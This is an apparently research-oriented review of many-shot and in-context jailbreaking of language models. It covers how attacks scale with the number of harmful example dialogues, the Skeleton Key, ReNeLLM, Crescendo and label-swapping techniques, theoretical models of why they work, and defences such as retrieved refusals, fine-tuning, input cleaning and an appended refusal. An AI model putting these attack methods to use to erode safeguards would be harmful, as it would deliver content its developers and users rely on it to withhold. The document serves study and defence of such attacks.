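| Refusals in the prompt | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

As the derivation predicts, the side with more examples has the advantage. Two refusals almost eliminate the threat from one harmful example, but attacks with ten harmful examples still succeed more than half the time.

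The theory is less accurate about how many harmful examples each refusal cancels. It predicts that two refusals cancel two harmful examples, but they cancelled about one when there were five and nearly four when there were ten. These estimates come from linear interpolation in the undefended row, which reaches 36% at about four harmful examples and 56% at a little over six. The second refusal also contributed far less than the first, which is hard to reconcile with a constant Δ. One model and nine measurements are too few to establish the correct formula, and the examples on both sides and the test requests all came from AdvBench.

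### Later tests of fixed refusals

Putting the same few refusals in front of every request has worked poorly in later experiments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, gave models ten refusals against 32 harmful examples. The attack's success on HarmBench fell only from 63.5% to 55.0% on Llama 3.1, from 10.2% to 9.7% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 9.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of harmful examples is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the same 63.5% for Llama with 64 of them. Either way, the refusals were heavily outnumbered, so a small effect is roughly what we would expect if refusals and harmful examples cancel each other out. The low starting rates on the two commercial models are more relevant to the history of the attack than to this defence. But the paper also found that a refusal's effect depends greatly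 on its position in the prompt, which the number of examples alone can't explain.

Example refusals can even make a model less safe. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three refusals to prompts that already contained a safety instruction, and tried six common jailbreaks. One version of the instruction described a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant"), and the other described the task of giving safe answers. The table shows how much adding the refusals changed the share of safe replies on AdvBench, in percentage points.

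| Model | With the role instruction | With the task instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangu (7B) | +3.9 | −3.4 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen (7B) | +4.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | −1.9 | −10.7 |
| Qwen3 (8B), reasoning mode | −13.2 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen a role instruction and weaken a task instruction, but their evidence for the weakening is better. Their average gain for the role instruction leaves out the reasoning mode. Across all four datasets, the average change is −0.9 points for the role instruction, with a standard deviation of 5.4, and −4.0 points for the task instruction.

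They suggest that the examples draw attention away from the instruction, and one result supports this. Three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, lowered Qwen's share of safe replies under the task instruction from 96.5% to 75.3%, although nothing in them favours harmful output. In the mixture theory, adding a refusal can only reduce the risk, so the theory must be leaving out some harmful effect of adding text to the prompt. The refusals also had little room to improve safety, because these models already gave safe replies between 77% and 99% of the time with the instruction alone.

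### Choosing refusals to suit the attack

A fixed set of example refusals usually shows the model declining plainly worded requests, while a jailbreak disguises the request. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, in which the attacker urges the model to add a warning to dangerous material instead of refusing. The jailbreak succeeded 53.4% of the time on average across three small open-weight models. A fixed set of refusals reduced this only to 40.6%, and refusals written for a different jailbreak reduced it only to 42.5%.

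Safety context retrieval defends a model by adding a few example refusals to the prompt for each request, chosen from a large pool. The pool starts with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests and their refusals. When developers discover a new jailbreak, they apply it to a batch of harmful requests, pair the disguised requests with refusals and add them to the pool. A separate model converts each request into a list of numbers, with similar requests getting similar lists. When a user sends a message, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest requests in the pool and puts those exchanges in the prompt. A message that uses a known jailbreak therefore retrieves refusals of that same jailbreak.

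The software needed only 8 to 16 examples in the pool to find the right kind almost every time, both for Skeleton Key and for ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that hides the request in a task such as completing a piece of code. A developer can therefore respond to a new attack by adding examples to the pool, without retraining the model.

In a preliminary study, four suitable refusals brought the average success rate of new jailbreaks below 10%. In fuller tests with four retrieved refusals, Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM together still succeeded 16.2% of the time, down from 55.9% with no defence. Two retrieved refusals did nearly as well, at 18.5%, so the choice of examples apparently matters more than the number.

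The table compares average success rates for three jailbreaks that the researchers treated as new, and for an in-context attack with 50 harmful examples.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| 50 harmful examples | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |

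Retrieval helps most against attacks that often succeed despite the fixed refusals. It hardly helps against translation, where the fixed refusals already work well. In the derivation, retrieval raises Δ_S, the weight of each refusal, without taking up more space in the prompt.

The last row is hard to explain by one-for-one cancellation, under which a handful of refusals should hardly affect fifty harmful examples. The retrieved refusals come with an instruction to answer safely and ethically, which may partly explain the result. A written safety reminder with no examples reduced the same attack to 21.3%, so the refusals should not get credit for the whole effect.

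Retrieval also takes more memory and time than a fixed set. The model that searches the pool needs 29 gigabytes of graphics memory, which nearly doubles the total, and a test on general knowledge questions took 81.4 seconds instead of 48.9. A large provider could share one search model among many chatbots, but the extra time would remain. The effect on ordinary work was mixed. Llama 3.1's score on a programming test fell from 61.6% to 57.3%, Qwen's rose from 67.1% to 78.7%, and most results in mathematics and general knowledge changed by two points or less.

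The defence depends on somebody recognising a jailbreak and adding it to the pool. Until then, the search can only return refusals of older attacks that happen to resemble the new one. Chen, Wei and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows what the pool contains. Such an attacker could try to word a request so that the search returns unhelpful examples, and the adaptive attack on Vicuna is a reason to expect some success. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) have since tried to anticipate new attacks in *SafetyMem*. Their system stores patterns from past jailbreaks, revises its rules after each failure to detect one, and generates harder variants of known attacks before anyone uses them. They report substantially lower attack success rates on several models without retraining.

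## Why hundreds of harmful examples work better than a few

Wei and colleagues used at most twenty example dialogues in their experiments, and only ten or fifteen fit in the context windows of their smaller models. During 2023, the longest context windows grew from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, enough for several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with the extra space.

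### The attack on Claude 2.0 and its contemporaries

Many-shot jailbreaking is the in-context attack with dozens to hundreds of examples. Anil and colleagues used a model without harmlessness training to write the examples. The basic version needed a programming interface, because the chat apps of the time didn't let users insert an invented conversation history.

The researchers tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, all of which developers have since replaced. They used three kinds of prompt: requests that break providers' usage policies, yes-or-no questions that test for a malign personality, and ordinary questions that a jailbroken model answers with insults. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful response to the requests that break usage policies.

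| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. A researcher who stopped at eight examples would have concluded that Claude 2.0 was practically immune.

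Anil and colleagues oversimplify slightly when they say that the attack fails completely with five examples and works consistently with 256. Insults were much easier to obtain, with a success rate above 50% at about eight examples and above 90% at 256. On the policy-breaking requests, between 27% and 61% of attempts still failed with 205 examples. The personality questions fit the summary best, since all five models gave the malign answer almost every time after about 128 examples. Another part of the team repeated the attack on HarmBench with separate code, and it succeeded against Claude 2.0 more often than any other attack in that benchmark.

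An attacker who wants forbidden information usually doesn't have examples of it, so the researchers also tried examples on other topics. When the final request was about deception and all the examples were about discrimination, the attack failed. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked as well as with examples of deception. Most other categories showed a similar pattern, although mismatched examples were usually somewhat less effective than matching ones. A plausible reason is that examples of a single kind are evidence for a narrow pattern, such as an assistant with prejudices, while varied examples are evidence for an assistant that answers everything.

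The attack also works when the dialogue format changes. Anil and colleagues swapped the labels for user and assistant, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". If anything, these changes made the attack somewhat more effective. In one test they used "banana" and "orange" as the labels, and over the first few exchanges the model's internal representations of these words came to resemble those of the real labels. Developers therefore can't rely on detecting the standard dialogue format.

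### The power law

A success rate near zero hides any progress the attacker is making, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful responses. On every kind of test, its average followed the formula

expected −ln *P*(harmful response) = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*,

where *n* is the number of examples. A relationship of this form is a power law. With *K* = 0, it becomes a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic:

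ln(expected −ln *P*) = ln *C* − α ln *n*.

*C*, the intercept, sets the height of the line. It is the negative log-likelihood after one example, and a higher value means the model starts out less likely to give the harmful response. The exponent α is the steepness of the line, or how fast the model learns from the examples. *K* is a floor that the negative log-likelihood can't go below, however many examples the prompt contains.

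Suppose *K* = 0 and *C* = 10, and the attacker wants to bring the negative log-likelihood down to 1, where the response has a probability of about 37%. The number of examples needed is

*n* = (*C*/1)^(1/α).

At α = 0.5 this is 10², or 100 examples, and at α = 0.7 it is about 27. Doubling *C* to 20 raises these numbers to 400 and 72, so a better starting point protects a slow learner more than a fast one. A high enough floor can protect the model completely. With *C* = 10 and α = 0.5, a floor of *K* = 0.5 raises the requirement from 100 examples to 400, and at *K* = 1 the attacker never reaches the target.

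The formula gives an infinite value at *n* = 0, so it can't describe a request with no examples. Anil and colleagues found that a "bounded" version, *C*(1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−α) + *K*, where *n*₀ is another constant, fits better when there are few examples. The formula also doesn't directly predict the attack success rate. For a yes-or-no question, the negative log-likelihood directly gives the probability of the malign answer. For a long written answer, it is a sum over all the tokens of one particular text, and the measured values run into the hundreds, so that exact text is extremely improbable even when the model is almost certain to write something harmful.

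Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law in harmless learning when they tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. They infer that the attack probably uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer can't remove what makes the attack work without also making the model worse at learning from a user's legitimate examples. However, the similar curves are only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, because very different processes can produce power laws.

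### Larger models learned faster

Anil and colleagues also attacked Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to have larger exponents and needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful response. In the calculation above, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the number of examples the attacker needs by almost three quarters. Making a model better at learning from its context may therefore also make this attack easier.

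The pattern doesn't hold for every task. On an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a formula with separate terms for examples and size:

*C*₁(1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−α₁) + *C*₂(1 + *N*/*N*₀)^(−α₂),

where *N* is the number of parameters. In this formula, size lowers the floor but leaves the learning exponent α₁ unchanged. It fitted well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It failed on questions about psychopathy. Larger models were more vulnerable in the safety tests, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that the exponent grows with size.

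### The mixture model predicts a different curve

The two-distribution mixture from Wei and colleagues' theory is the simplest candidate explanation. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) used the same idea in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* to prove a more general result. If a model is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a clearly distinguishable ill-behaved part, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour, however small the ill-behaved part's weight *λ*. Training that makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it therefore can't make a model safe against prompts of unlimited length.

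They tested the theory by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) to be disagreeable and feeding its sentences to the ordinary chat model. From the fitted values, they predicted that the chat model would turn disagreeable after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that length. Claude 2.0 needed far more text before it gave instructions for crimes. One likely reason is that each sentence from the disagreeable copy was strong evidence for the behaviour under test, while a dialogue about one crime is weaker evidence of how the assistant will handle another.

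The mixture also predicts the shape of the curve. In the earlier derivation, each harmful example multiplies the odds of the harmful distribution by e^Δ. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a typical harmful response after *n* examples is then

ln(1 + [(1 − *λ*)/*λ*] × e^(−*n*Δ)).

The mixture's curve falls in a nearly straight line while the safe distribution dominates, then shrinks exponentially towards zero. The table compares it with the power law for *C* = 10, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. The mixture uses ln(1/*λ*) = 10 and Δ ≈ 0.095 so that both curves start near 10 and reach 1 at a hundred examples.

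| Examples | Power law | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 0.0001 |
| 400 | 0.5 | about 10⁻¹² |

Under the mixture, the attacker makes modest progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeds, whereas under the power law each additional example helps less than the one before.

The success rates on Claude 2.0 also suggest diminishing returns, as Wei and colleagues' results on GPT-4 did. In the deception category, each additional example raised the log-odds of success by about 0.21 between 8 and 16 examples but by only 0.009 between 64 and 128. Each doubling had a much steadier effect, raising the log-odds by between 0.6 and 1.7. Under the power law, doubling also has a regular effect: when the harmful response is already likely and *K* = 0, each doubling multiplies the odds against it by 2^(−α).

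### What the mismatch says about the explanations

The mismatch rules out a mixture in which every example carries the same evidence for every request. But Anil and colleagues fitted their law to averages over many requests, and averaging can change the shape of a curve. Suppose each request follows an exponential curve with its own decay rate Δ. The easy requests soon contribute almost nothing to the average, while the difficult ones keep it high. If the rates follow a gamma distribution (a common choice for positive quantities), the average of e^(−*n*Δ) is exactly (1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−α), which has the form of the bounded power law. The simple mixture could then describe each request correctly even though it doesn't fit the average. Fitting a separate curve to each request would test this.

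Another possibility is that later examples really do carry less evidence. Wolf and colleagues show that their main result survives if the separation between the two distributions shrinks as a power of the prompt's length. Bigelow and colleagues, whose formula makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, give the strongest support for this version. Writing the evidence as *γn*^(1−δ), where *γ* is the strength of the first example and δ the discount on later ones, the model switches to the new behaviour when

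*n* = (*B*/*γ*)^(1/(1−δ)),

where *B* is the log-odds against that behaviour at the start. With *B* = 10, *γ* = 1 and δ = 0.5, the switch comes at 100 examples. Across their experiments, in which they also strengthened or weakened the behaviour by changing the model's internal activations, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The formula also explains why many-shot attacks can seem to start working abruptly. The evidence accumulates gradually, but the probability rises along an S-shaped curve.

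Even this formula isn't a true power law, because its negative log-likelihood eventually falls faster than any power of *n*. An exact power law would require evidence to grow with the logarithm of the number of examples. Over the 128 examples that Bigelow and colleagues used, the formula and a power law can look much alike.

Arora and colleagues compared a Bayesian formula with the power law. The Bayesian formula keeps the evidence from each example constant and adds a coefficient for how efficiently the model uses it. Across seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the formulas they tried weren't statistically significant. On small models trained on artificial data, they fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest, and the Bayesian formula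 had an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. But they scored all the fits on probabilities, which hides differences between the fits when a response is almost impossible or almost certain. They conclude only that Bayesian updating is compatible with how the models behave.

In a comparison of the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, safety training lowered the starting belief in harmful behaviour, but with enough harmful examples the belief reached its ceiling in both versions.

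A Bayesian account describes what the model's computation amounts to without saying which components carry it out. One candidate is the induction head, a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified model built on this idea. Each example produces a signal, *v*ᵢ, and one attention head averages the signals:

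*h* = (1/*n*)(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ).

The rest of the network turns *h* into a response. The signals vary randomly from example to example, so their average is noisy, with a variance proportional to 1/*n*. Errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, leaving an effect proportional to the variance. The gap between the probability of success and its final value therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1.

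This shows that a power law can arise from plain averaging, without a mechanism specific to jailbreaks. But the exponent is 1 for a model of any size, so the account alone doesn't explain why larger Claude models learned faster. Anil and colleagues also left it to others to check whether real models work this way. Of the proposed explanations, updating with diminishing evidence has the best support, and the induction-head account could describe part of how a network does this updating.

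### Whether the content or the length does the damage

These explanations all depend on the model learning from what the examples contain. But a prompt with more examples is also longer, and length alone may weaken refusals. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of length and content by filling prompts with up to 128,000 tokens of harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, one exchange repeated hundreds of times, ordinary prose, or meaningless dummy text. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families on 50 requests that models had refused without added text.

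Kim and colleagues found that the content of the examples mattered little. Harmless exchanges weakened the Llama models at least as much as harmful ones did, and repeating a single exchange worked better than using hundreds of different harmful ones. Meaningless text was also effective, especially on Llama 3.1. The attack's success depended mainly on the total length of the text, whether 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges filled it. Varied topics brought no consistent advantage, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own examples came from public datasets that the models may already have seen.

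These results are limited evidence about many-shot jailbreaking because the main tests added an instruction giving the model a secret role, which is itself a jailbreak. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. With the malicious instructions, success rose at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum, a pattern that does not resemble a power law. The long text may have made an existing jailbreak more effective without teaching the model anything.

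Meta reported that it had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, so harmful examples may have triggered resistance that harmless ones didn't. Results from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation, since harmful examples increased its harmful responses and harmless ones did not weaken its resistance. The finished model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. A filter that looks only for harmful examples would miss attacks that use harmless ones.

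In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) also weakened refusals with long harmless text, but without a secret role. They used 80 HarmBench requests to compare this method with a many-shot attack. The table gives the success rate of each approach, with one row per model.

| Model | Request alone | Long harmless text | Many-shot attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
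| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

Harmful examples worked far better than harmless text on Gemini, so their content must matter there. On Llama and Qwen, harmless text worked better. Mistral refused less often as the harmless text grew longer, but the attack succeeded slightly less often, apparently because the model became worse at completing the task.

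Harmless text on the subject of the request raised success on Llama much more than unrelated web code of the same length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Shah and colleagues found that, with 20,000 tokens of text, the attack worked best when the request came first and much less well when it came last. A many-shot prompt puts the request last, so it probably gains less from this effect than an attack that puts it first.

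Many harmful examples therefore seem to work better than a few for two reasons. A long prompt can make refusal less reliable, perhaps because safety training consists mostly of short conversations. The examples can also teach the model to comply. The best evidence for this second effect is the experiment with mismatched topics on Claude 2.0, in which many examples from one category failed but a similar number from several categories succeeded. An experiment that only measures how well harmful examples work as the prompt gets longer can't separate the two effects. It also needs harmless text of the same length as a control.

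### How much room attackers have in late 2026

Context windows of about a million tokens are now standard in leading commercial models. Anthropic lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which up to 922,000 can be input. For older models from the same companies, Chen and colleagues' 2026 work on many-shot attacks lists 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 200,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it also lists a million for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the largest windows in general use have grown less than the typical ones.

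If the 70,000-token prompts for Claude 2.0 held 205 examples, each example took about 340 tokens. A window of a million tokens would then hold roughly 2,900, or 14 times as many. With *K* = 0 and an exponent of 0.5, that increase would divide the negative log-likelihood by about 3.8. At Anthropic's listed input prices, a million-token prompt would cost $8 on Fable 5.2 and ten cents at the cheapest rate for Haiku 5.5.

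This calculation extends the law far beyond the lengths that Anil and colleagues tested, and to models with different training. Many models also become unreliable when their context windows are nearly full, so Arora and colleagues discarded the last tenth of each window. More recent attack figures don't show whether the extrapolation holds, because they come from much shorter prompts. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the average prompt had 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o and 5,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, including the text of their defence. These prompts filled about 2% and 0.5% of the models' windows, so low success rates in such tests are weak evidence about an attacker who uses the rest.

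## Defending a model whose context is full of harmful examples

A developer can defend against many-shot jailbreaking by training the model differently or by adding text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tried both on Claude 2.0 models and judged the training methods by their effect on the power law. Raising the intercept *C* only increases the number of examples an attacker needs, whereas reducing the exponent α to 0 would stop further examples from helping.

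### How training changed the power law

Ordinary safety training, whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on general dialogues, raised the intercept but didn't lower the exponent. According to one caption in the paper, the intercept fell, but this must be a mistake, since a less likely response has a higher negative log-likelihood.

At α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, doubling *C* quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs, but the attack still works once the attacker supplies them. Anil and colleagues thought this increase might be enough to protect models with limited context windows. Since then, context windows have grown to hold about 14 times as many examples, enough to cancel a 3.8-fold increase in *C*. An attacker can also lower *C* by combining the examples with another jailbreak. On HarmBench, such combinations raised the success rate against Claude 2.0 from 31% to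 about 40%.

Anil and colleagues then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, each training prompt contained one to ten example exchanges followed by a new question. The questions and example answers could each be harmful or harmless, but the correct final answer was always harmless. In the reinforcement learning version, attacks with up to ten examples replaced the usual harmlessness prompts, and training penalised harmful replies. Both versions raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged. Neither version significantly shifted the floor *K*, though such a shift could also have stopped the attack.

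After the supervised training, adding more harmless examples to the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, but each added harmful example still made a harmful answer more likely.

### Training on longer attacks

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) did flatten the curve for harmful examples on Llama 3.1 8B by combining fine-tuning with input cleaning. In input cleaning, the provider strips the official turn markers from whatever the user sends, so the attacker has to write the invented dialogue with made-up labels.

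The researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing between 8 and 65 harmful exchanges and ending with a proper refusal or a polite answer, and the model trained only on that final reply. Half of the attacks used the official markers and half used invented labels. The set also included ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and number-sequence puzzles, to preserve in-context learning.

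The table shows how often the model replied inappropriately after 48 harmful examples (28 for the third set of requests), averaged over two language model judges. Fine-tuning used other examples from the first set and the insults, but none from the second or third set.

| Test | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, first set | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
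| Harmful requests, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Input cleaning alone stopped almost all the attacks that used harmful requests, but this may not carry over to stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect a model with 8 billion parameters fails to recognise a dialogue with unfamiliar labels. On Claude 2.0, changing the labels made the attack slightly more effective.

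They also measured the slope of the curve, which is the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood with each doubling of the number of examples. A negative slope means the attack gets stronger as examples are added. On the insults, the slope was −0.013 with or without input cleaning, and fine-tuning brought it to 0.001. On the second and third sets of harmful requests, the slope became slightly positive, so extra examples made the harmful reply a little less likely. On the first set it remained negative, at −0.011 with fine-tuning and −0.013 with both defences.

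Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and those for Claude 2.0 to the invented labels in their training data. The length of the attacks may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested supervised training on attacks with up to thirty, so their tests included attacks longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery tested no attack longer than those they had trained on. Their flat slopes show that training can work within the range of lengths it covers, but not whether it works on longer attacks.

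Ackerman and Panickssery could have tested much longer attacks. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with the same family of models. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on the first set of requests at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. This estimate may be too low, because they assume that jailbreaks begin when the negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1. With input cleaning alone, the original model was slightly below that level at 48 examples, and 99% of its replies were still appropriate.

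Fine-tuning made the model only slightly worse for ordinary use. It reduced over-refusal without weakening the model's refusal of harmful requests. To test in-context learning, the researchers gave the model up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", and checked whether it could continue the pattern without instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. But this task resembles the number puzzles in the training set, and nobody checked whether a user could still teach the model a tone or a format through example dialogues, which look more like the attack. On a general test of conversation, the average score went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the judges compared replies in ordinary conversations side by side, they preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the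 fine-tuned model's about 20%, apparently because fine-tuning had made the style plainer.

Some newer models also resist long attacks without added defences. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) put up to 128 example dialogues before each of 1,404 harmful requests. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the mixture of harmful and harmless examples. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist many-shot attacks. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B all complied more often as the share of harmful examples grew.

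The type of training can also change what a model learns from examples in its prompt. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo from different stages of training, which its developers publish. After supervised fine-tuning alone, adding harmless exchanges to a prompt with harmful ones made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, as if it were learning to answer everything. After preference optimisation, the harmless exchanges had no detectable effect.

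### Refusals before the attack and warnings around it

Anil and colleagues also tested the in-context defence that Wei and colleagues had proposed for short attacks. Placing 20 example refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful examples reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Without a defence, the average success rate across their four categories of request rose from 46% at 128 harmful examples to 59% at 205. At that rate, a seven-point fall is equivalent to removing roughly forty harmful examples, so each refusal cancelled about two. Neutralising the attack this way would take many more refusals, and developers would have to keep adding them as attacks grew, which Anil and colleagues considered impractical.

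Written warnings worked far better. A paragraph before the prompt told the model that the coming question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. A line after the prompt reminded it to reply only if this didn't conflict with its principles. Together, the warnings reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, and they also worked against shorter attacks. The experiment doesn't show which warning caused the drop, or whether the warnings worked because of their content or because one of them came last. Anil and colleagues left the effect on harmless requests for others to test. When they announced the attack in April 2024, they reported that they had briefed other developers in advance and put mitigations in place on Anthropic's systems, but the announcement's opening summary gave no details.

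### Harmful examples as implicit fine-tuning

SafeEnd, a 2026 defence, also puts its text last. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, after trying to explain why extra harmful examples strengthen the attack.

The internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were recorded at the last token of prompts that all ended with the same harmful request, then plotted on a two-dimensional map whose axes came from harmful and harmless requests presented on their own. With one harmful example in the prompt, the final request lay among the harmful ones. It moved towards the harmless ones as the number of examples rose to 2, 4 and 8, and at 16 it was fully on the harmless side.

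Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as implicit fine-tuning. In their view, processing *N* harmful examples has the same effect on the model as briefly training it on them, except that the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. If they are right, example dialogues and fine-tuning work by the same mechanism, and a developer could cancel the effect of harmful examples by adding safe ones to the same prompt.

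The drift itself doesn't establish this. A request can apparently cross the map without the model complying, because 32 harmful examples succeeded only 22% of the time on Qwen. The theoretical support comes mainly from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. They study one block of a language model, in which an attention layer feeds a small neural network with a first weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for a token without the examples, and *a* + *δ* its output with them. The next step then computes *W*(*a* + *δ*). Now define a change to the weights,

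Δ*W* = *Wδa*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

Since *a*ᵀ*a* = ‖*a*‖², it follows that

(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa* + *Wδ* = *W*(*a* + *δ*).

The block therefore gives exactly the same output with the examples in the prompt as it would with altered weights and no examples. Adding the examples one token at a time produces a sequence of weight changes, which can take the form of gradient descent, the standard training method.

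The result is exact, but it is weaker than the word "fine-tuning" suggests. The change Δ*W* depends on *a*, so it differs from token to token, whereas real fine-tuning produces the same weights for every input. The equation also holds for an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of added changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen objective. They prove an exact match with training on the examples only for simplified attention with hand-picked weights on a simple regression task. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula to more of the network but leaves models trained on language for later work.

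*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) gives reason to doubt that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. It compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on a real language model, LLaMA 7B, and found that the two changed the model's predictions in different ways. In-context learning was also sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch is not, because it averages over them. The paper concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. The objection about order is weaker against the version that Chen and colleagues have in mind, because training on one example at a time can depend on order.

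Their own derivation has a more basic gap. They define the activation after the examples as the activation after a small training step and then approximate the difference to first order:

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ −(*η*/*N*) × Σ ∇*Z*(*x*)∇*L*ᵢ.

Here *Z*(*x*) is the activation for request *x*, *L*ᵢ is the training loss on example *i*, and *η* is the size of the step. The formula shows how a small amount of fine-tuning would move the activation, but it assumes that the examples act like fine-tuning, which is the claim it was meant to prove. Because the formula also divides by *N*, sixteen similar examples should move the activation about as far as one does, unless *η* grows with *N*, so it doesn't explain why longer attacks are stronger. Chen and colleagues call the two processes "functionally equivalent" in one place and an approximation in another, but their evidence supports only a loose analogy.

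### One refusal after the request

The SafeEnd defence can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. After the user's request, it adds one fixed exchange in which someone asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines. The prompt becomes (*C*, *x*, *S*), where *C* now stands for the attacker's examples, *x* for the request and *S* for the added exchange.

Chen and colleagues tested the same exchange in three positions on Llama 3.1 8B. Crescendo, the other attack in the table, gradually leads the model towards harmful content over several turns.

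| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
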